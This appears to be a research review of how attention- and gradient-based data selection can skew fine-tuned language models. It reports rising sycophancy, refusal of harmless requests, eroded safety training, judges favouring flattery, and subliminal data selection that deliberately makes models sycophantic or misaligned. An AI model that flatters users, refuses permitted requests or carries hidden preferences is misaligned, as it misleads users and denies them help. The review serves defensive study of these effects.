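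With preference pairs, $f$ has to be the difference between the two responses. A selector that favours long responses won't make a model write longer responses if the rejected ones are just as long as the preferred ones.

### From skewed data to skewed models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models average out the skews in preference data. In 2,500 pairs used to train four reward models, annotators preferred the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response had it. The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. Preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time.

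Some of that preference was justified, since the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of the list pairs. They failed more clearly on jargon. Annotators had preferred the response with jargon in only 54.4% of the training pairs where one response used it, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. Lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

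Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse cut the average gap between the models' and people's rates of preference from 20.5 points to 10.0. Existing skews in preference data can evidently survive training, so if a pipeline adds to them, the errors may not cancel. A selector that was twice as likely to keep a pair when the list version had won would raise the 65.5% to 79%.

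### What attention could favour

Several features may receive high attention weights for reasons unrelated to their value for training. In the table, an effect on trained models is "shown" if an experiment varied the bias and measured the change in the model's behaviour, "indicated" if there is related evidence from training, and "only inferred" otherwise.

| Feature | Why attention may favour it | Effect on trained models |
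|---|---|---|
| Early position | Attention sinks, and a mask that hides later tokens | Only inferred |
| Punctuation | Its position can hold information from nearby words | Indicated, but the known effect is beneficial |
| Verdict-like words | They may resemble the verdict that the scoring model is about to give | Only inferred |
| Length | A long example has more chances to contain a high-scoring token | Indicated |
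| Passages that lower quality | Attention weights can't be negative | Only inferred |

None of these effects has been demonstrated. The closest test for early position removed AttentionPO's correction for the first token, and most benchmark scores changed little. The design of DPO may explain this. Huang and colleagues trained the Instruct model on pairs of responses that it had written itself, so many pairs probably open with the same word. When they do, the first token has the same log ratio in both responses, because that ratio depends only on the prompt and the word. If the two coefficients are also similar, the first token nearly cancels out of the loss, however large its weight.

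The evidence on whether punctuation should get credit is mixed. In one example, Attention Based Credit put much of a film review's reward on the final full stop, which looks like a mistake. But FlowTracer improved accuracy in mathematics by giving extra credit only to delimiters.

AttentionPO's most heavily weighted tokens include "True" and "No", although short answers may account for this. TRIM selected longer examples than LESS did, but the experiment didn't measure whether the trained models also wrote longer answers. Other selectors that favour long answers do lead trained models to write longer ones.

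It is well documented that scoring models credit bad passages, since removing the word with the most attention often raised a classifier's confidence. Nobody has yet traced that error into a model trained using those weights.

### Faithful measures of bad influences

Even an importance signal that is perfectly faithful to the scoring model reinforces whatever that model overrates, such as the courteous openings in the earlier example. If the reward model overvalues jargon, as some do, random weights would do less harm than faithful ones.

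The same applies to social prejudice. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges show biases that mirror human prejudice, including unequal treatment by gender and authority. It also notes that preference data can contain annotators' prejudices. If a model rates a biography partly by its pronouns, a faithful importance signal must give weight to those pronouns. Low attention to the pronouns wouldn't show that the model ignores them, since researchers have trained models to rely on gendered words while giving them almost no attention.

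A scoring model can even pass on a preference through its labels for unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model generated five continuations of a list of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. It preferred the continuation whose probability rose most under that instruction compared with a neutral one.

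After DPO training on these pairs, the first model favoured cats or lions more than a control did. Swapping the preferred and rejected lists had the opposite effect for cats, so the labels must have carried the preference. The effects were weak for pandas. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and earlier work had found that such transfer is stronger when the models match.

A faithful measure is still useful here because it can help people find a prejudice and then decide to remove it. Using the measure directly as a training weight skips that decision.

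### When a model scores its own data

If each version of a model selects the training data for the next, a bias can compound. In the earlier example, 20% of the responses have lists, the top-scoring 10% go into training, and 36% of those selected have lists. If the next model writes lists at that rate and scores them with the same bias, the share rises to 58% in the second selection and 77% in the third. These figures assume that no outside data enter the process and that each model reproduces the share in its training data exactly.

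Experiments suggest the danger is real but not inevitable. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which political bias grew over repeated rounds, and other work in which models increasingly favoured their own outputs. In some of Magistrali and colleagues' experiments, the transmitted animal preference also grew in a second round. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that loops of this kind don't stabilise themselves, even on tasks with checkable answers. It adds that training dynamics can make a model worse even when the reward model isn't at fault.

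AttentionPO mostly avoids this feedback loop within a single training run, because it takes the attention weights once, from the starting model, and its preference labels come from GPT-4 or a separate reward model. A loop would arise only if a team used the finished model to weight the next dataset. Methods that take attention weights from a reasoning model as it trains are more prone to a loop, because every update can change the weights used for the next one.

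*PriFT* (2026) studied a related problem in supervised fine-tuning, using token weights based on a model's predictions instead of its attention. On medical questions, token weights from a frozen pretrained model worked better than those from the model being trained. The more fine-tuning the scoring model had already been through, the less useful its token weights were. Freezing the scoring model therefore looks like a sensible default, although any bias it has will remain unchanged throughout training.

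Outside data can slow the process as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lists retaining real data and checking generated samples among the remedies. In the list example, if half of each training set came from the original pool, the first round would end with 28% lists instead of 36%.

### Selection changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that data selection can change a model's values or manner comes from signals other than attention. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on subsets of about 300,000 instruction examples, with no preference training. They compared random selection with methods that favoured high training loss, high quality ratings or a wide range of topics, and kept the number of tokens the same in every subset.

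The table shows results for 10% of the pool, over three random seeds. The sycophancy column gives the error rate on prompts with false premises or leading opinions.

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average answer, tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
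| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |

The loss and quality selectors differ by only 0.8 points on the task score, but by 8.2 points on refusing harmful requests. Selecting for high loss made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. The table reports variation between seeds only for the task score, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

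Zeng and colleagues also compared the selected examples with the pool. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality selection as in the pool and 1.42 times as common in the loss selection, and the models trained on these selections both wrote longer answers. Examples that agreed with the user's premise were most over-represented in the loss selection, at 1.31 times their share of the pool, and the model trained on that selection made the most sycophancy errors.

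Refusals were 1.25 times as common in the loss selection, yet the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests. Counting refusals can't show whether the selected examples teach a model *which* requests to refuse.

Selecting a smaller share of the pool had a larger effect, as in the example with lists. Zeng and colleagues' index of behavioural change for the loss selector was 0.57 when it kept 1% of the pool and 0.29 when it kept 25%. The scale of this index is doubtful, because it is defined relative to the variation between random runs, and values below 1 would therefore mean that the changes were smaller than the noise. The raw results in the table are easier to interpret.

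### Large gradients and hard examples

A signal can also favour examples that undo earlier safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from a set of 15,000 either at random or by the size of the gradient each produced. They then measured how often harmful prompts succeeded.

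| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

A large gradient means that an example would change the model a lot, so a pipeline might treat it as important. Here the largest gradients came mainly from short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the brief target conflicted with the model's tendency to write at length, so gradient size partly reflected the format of the answer. In a later experiment, limiting the size of every gradient during training helped much less than selection did, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation.

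In the later experiments, which trained models on four tasks in turn, examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better than those near the median, but they lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues) describes another bias in gradient norms, which depend on response length. Switching from attention to gradients therefore still requires checks for errors tied to a feature of the examples, such as length.

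Difficulty can also be a misleading signal for selecting data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of preference pairs by training models with DPO on half of the data and calculating the loss on the other half. Adding the hard pairs to the easy ones in training lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models on one dataset, and the same pattern appeared on a second. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause.

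Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This matters for selectors such as GATEAU, which uses misplaced attention as a sign that an example is difficult and therefore valuable. Even if GATEAU identifies difficulty correctly, which is uncertain, difficult examples aren't always the ones to train on. However, Gao and colleagues studied preference pairs, while GATEAU selects examples for supervised fine-tuning.

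*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with influence, a measure of how far a preference pair's gradient points in the direction that improves performance on a validation set. On two small models, pairs with medium influence worked better than those with the highest influence, which led to overfitting. Some pairs also helped one model and harmed another.

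These studies show that selecting training examples can change a model's safety and manner even when every example looks harmless, and that a plausible measure of importance can pick the wrong examples. None of them tests attention as the measure. Evaluations of the attention pipelines described earlier mostly cover task accuracy, reward or judges' ratings, so changes in refusal and sycophancy remain largely unmeasured.

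### Whether only the results matter

A practitioner can reply that only the trained model's results matter. Teams choose a learning rate by trying several and keeping the one that works, without asking whether it faithfully explains anything, and they should judge attention the same way. By that standard, attention has sometimes done well. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, choosing tokens by attention mostly beat choosing them at random or by gradients, while SelfCite's ablation-based labels did harm until the researchers corrected for length. In both cases, a team that insisted on faithful weights could have ended up with a worse model.

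This reply is right about the standard, but the usual benchmarks cover only some of the results. Zeng and colleagues make the point with a single training step. Let $\bar{g}_A$ and $\bar{g}_B$ be the average gradients of two selections, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $J$ a matrix that converts changes in the model's parameters into changes in behaviour. To a first approximation, the two models then differ in behaviour by

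$$\Delta b \approx -\eta \, J (\bar{g}_A - \bar{g}_B)$$

Models with equal task scores can still differ in ways that don't affect the task. Bach and colleagues trained Llama models on the full data, a random subset, or examples with medium gradients. Average task performance was nearly equal, at 46.5%, 46.8% and 46.4% respectively, so the task scores alone give no reason to prefer any of the three models. But harmful prompts succeeded 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3% of the time, though these rates varied widely between stages of training.

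Averages can also hide where a gain comes from. For example, a single programming benchmark accounts for much of the advantage of Dutulescu and colleagues' method over uniform coefficients. Failures in rare situations are even easier to miss. If a model starts to fail on 40% of a category that makes up 2% of the test, the average falls by only 0.8 points.

When a benchmark uses a language model as the judge, the judge may also share the scoring model's bias. AttentionPO's main results all come from such benchmarks. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An importance signal that favoured flattery could therefore raise a model's score while making the model worse. AlpacaEval's correction for length wouldn't remove this effect.

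If attention weights help only because they favour worked solutions in one dataset, using them on another may have no effect or do harm. The argument that good results justify the method is therefore strongest for a team that tests its own final model on everything it cares about, and weaker as a reason to recommend the method to others.

### Uniform and shuffled controls

A uniform control should use the same code, data and settings as the main run. A team also needs a shuffled control to find out whether attention put the weights in the right places.

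Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a good template for this design in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They fine-tuned two language models on human answers from two websites where users had voted on several answers to each question. One run weighted the answers equally, and another gave more weight to the answers people preferred. They then trained ten shuffled controls for each of the four combinations of model and website, reassigning the same weights at random among the answers to each question.

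In all forty shuffled runs, the models predicted new human answers worse than they did with equal weighting. Weights based on real preferences also made these predictions worse, but they improved the models' fit to human preferences more than any shuffled run did. So uneven weights hurt prediction wherever they were placed, but their placement affected how well the models fit human preferences.

If people give two answers equally often, a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other learns to give the second too rarely. It fits what people write equally badly whichever answer gets the 0.8. Comparing real weights with uniform ones therefore mixes the benefit of placing weight well with the harm of weighting unevenly, and the shuffled control separates the two effects.

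If real weights do better than shuffled ones but worse than uniform ones, the importance signal is informative but the weights are probably too uneven, so less uneven weights would be worth trying. If real and shuffled weights both beat uniform ones by the same margin, the signal has added nothing.

With ten shuffles, the real weights would come first among the eleven runs about 9% of the time if placement made no difference. Nineteen shuffles would lower this to 5%. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the real weights came first in all four settings, which would happen by chance about once in 15,000 tries if the settings were independent.

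Shuffling attention weights within groups of tokens can test a suspected bias. To test for a bias toward punctuation, a team could shuffle the weights among punctuation marks and, separately, among words. Punctuation would keep its total weight, but the weights would no longer be tied to particular words. If the shuffled weights worked as well as the original ones, the benefit would have come from how much weight punctuation gets overall. Shuffling weights among tokens at similar positions would test for a bias toward early tokens in the same way.

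For whole examples, the equivalent control is a random subset with the same number of tokens and the same mix of topics. Zeng and colleagues used both controls. Matching topics isn't enough. Balancing topics in their quality selection reduced the change in answer length only from 12.3 to 10.8 on their scale, while balancing style as well reduced it to 4.4.

### Checking the signal and the selected data

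Ablation is practical on a sample even when the full dataset is too large. A team could take 200 passages, 40 of which have a suspected feature, and measure how much removing each one changes the scoring model's output, using about 400 forward passes. After putting both measures on the same scale, the team can subtract the ablation effect from the attention score and compare the average difference for passages with and without the feature. With this sample, a bias of half a standard deviation would be 2.8 standard errors from zero.

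That comparison is more useful than an overall correlation because it distinguishes random error from error tied to the feature. The team should repeat it with more than one kind of removal, as with any ablation. The comparison can't show whether the scoring model's influences are good, so people still need to read the passages that matter most.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on 5,000 preference pairs. Calculating influence from gradients took about ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, while a substitute that needs only forward passes took five minutes. The two methods' selections overlapped by 70% to 78%, depending on the model and the stage of training. These figures need a baseline, because two unrelated selectors that each keep 60% of the data would overlap by 60% on average.

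The team should also compare the selected data with the pool, feature by feature. Dividing a feature's share of the selection by its share of the pool gives an enrichment ratio, which is 1.8 for the lists that rise from 20% of the pool to 36% of the selection. For weighted tokens, the ratio uses the feature's share of the total weight instead of its share of the selection. For preference pairs, the team should count how often only the preferred response has the feature and how often only the rejected one does.

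Errors in labeling the features can hide a skew. Suppose refusals make up 5% of the pool and 9% of the selection, a true ratio of 1.8. A classifier that misses 10% of refusals and wrongly flags 4% of other responses would report 8.3% and 11.7%, a ratio of only 1.4. If $p$ is the reported share, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates of false alarms and missed cases, the corrected share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

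Zeng and colleagues estimate these error rates from a few hundred examples labeled by people for each family of features.

Some skews in training data can't be found by counting an obvious feature. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a deliberate test of this, using a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The researchers instructed a 1-billion-parameter model to be sycophantic, used it to score 740,000 ordinary preference pairs, and kept 25,000. DPO on this subset made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random subset did. Selecting data with an instruction to be evil similarly increased misalignment, and such effects can transfer to different models.

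Lecture notes from MIT explain how weak correlations in fine-tuning data can add up, even when the examples are unrelated in meaning to the resulting behaviour. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations is invisible in any one example, but over 25,000 examples it is about three times the standard error of the mean. Attention-based selection isn't guided by an instruction that targets a behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect such a targeted effect, but reading a sample of the selected pairs wouldn't rule one out.

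The team therefore needs to compare the trained model itself with one trained on random data, measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests, sycophancy, truthfulness and answer length as well as task performance. If the comparison reveals an unwanted change, the team can still keep the importance signal. Zeng and colleagues added a penalty to their quality selector whenever the selected examples differed from the pool in style, topic or refusals. The task score fell only from 71.6 to 71.4, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 14.4% to 10.5% and the average answer shortened from 207 tokens to 190. But refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 85.1% to 81.9%, which removed most of the model's improvement on that measure, so a team has to decide which changes to prevent.
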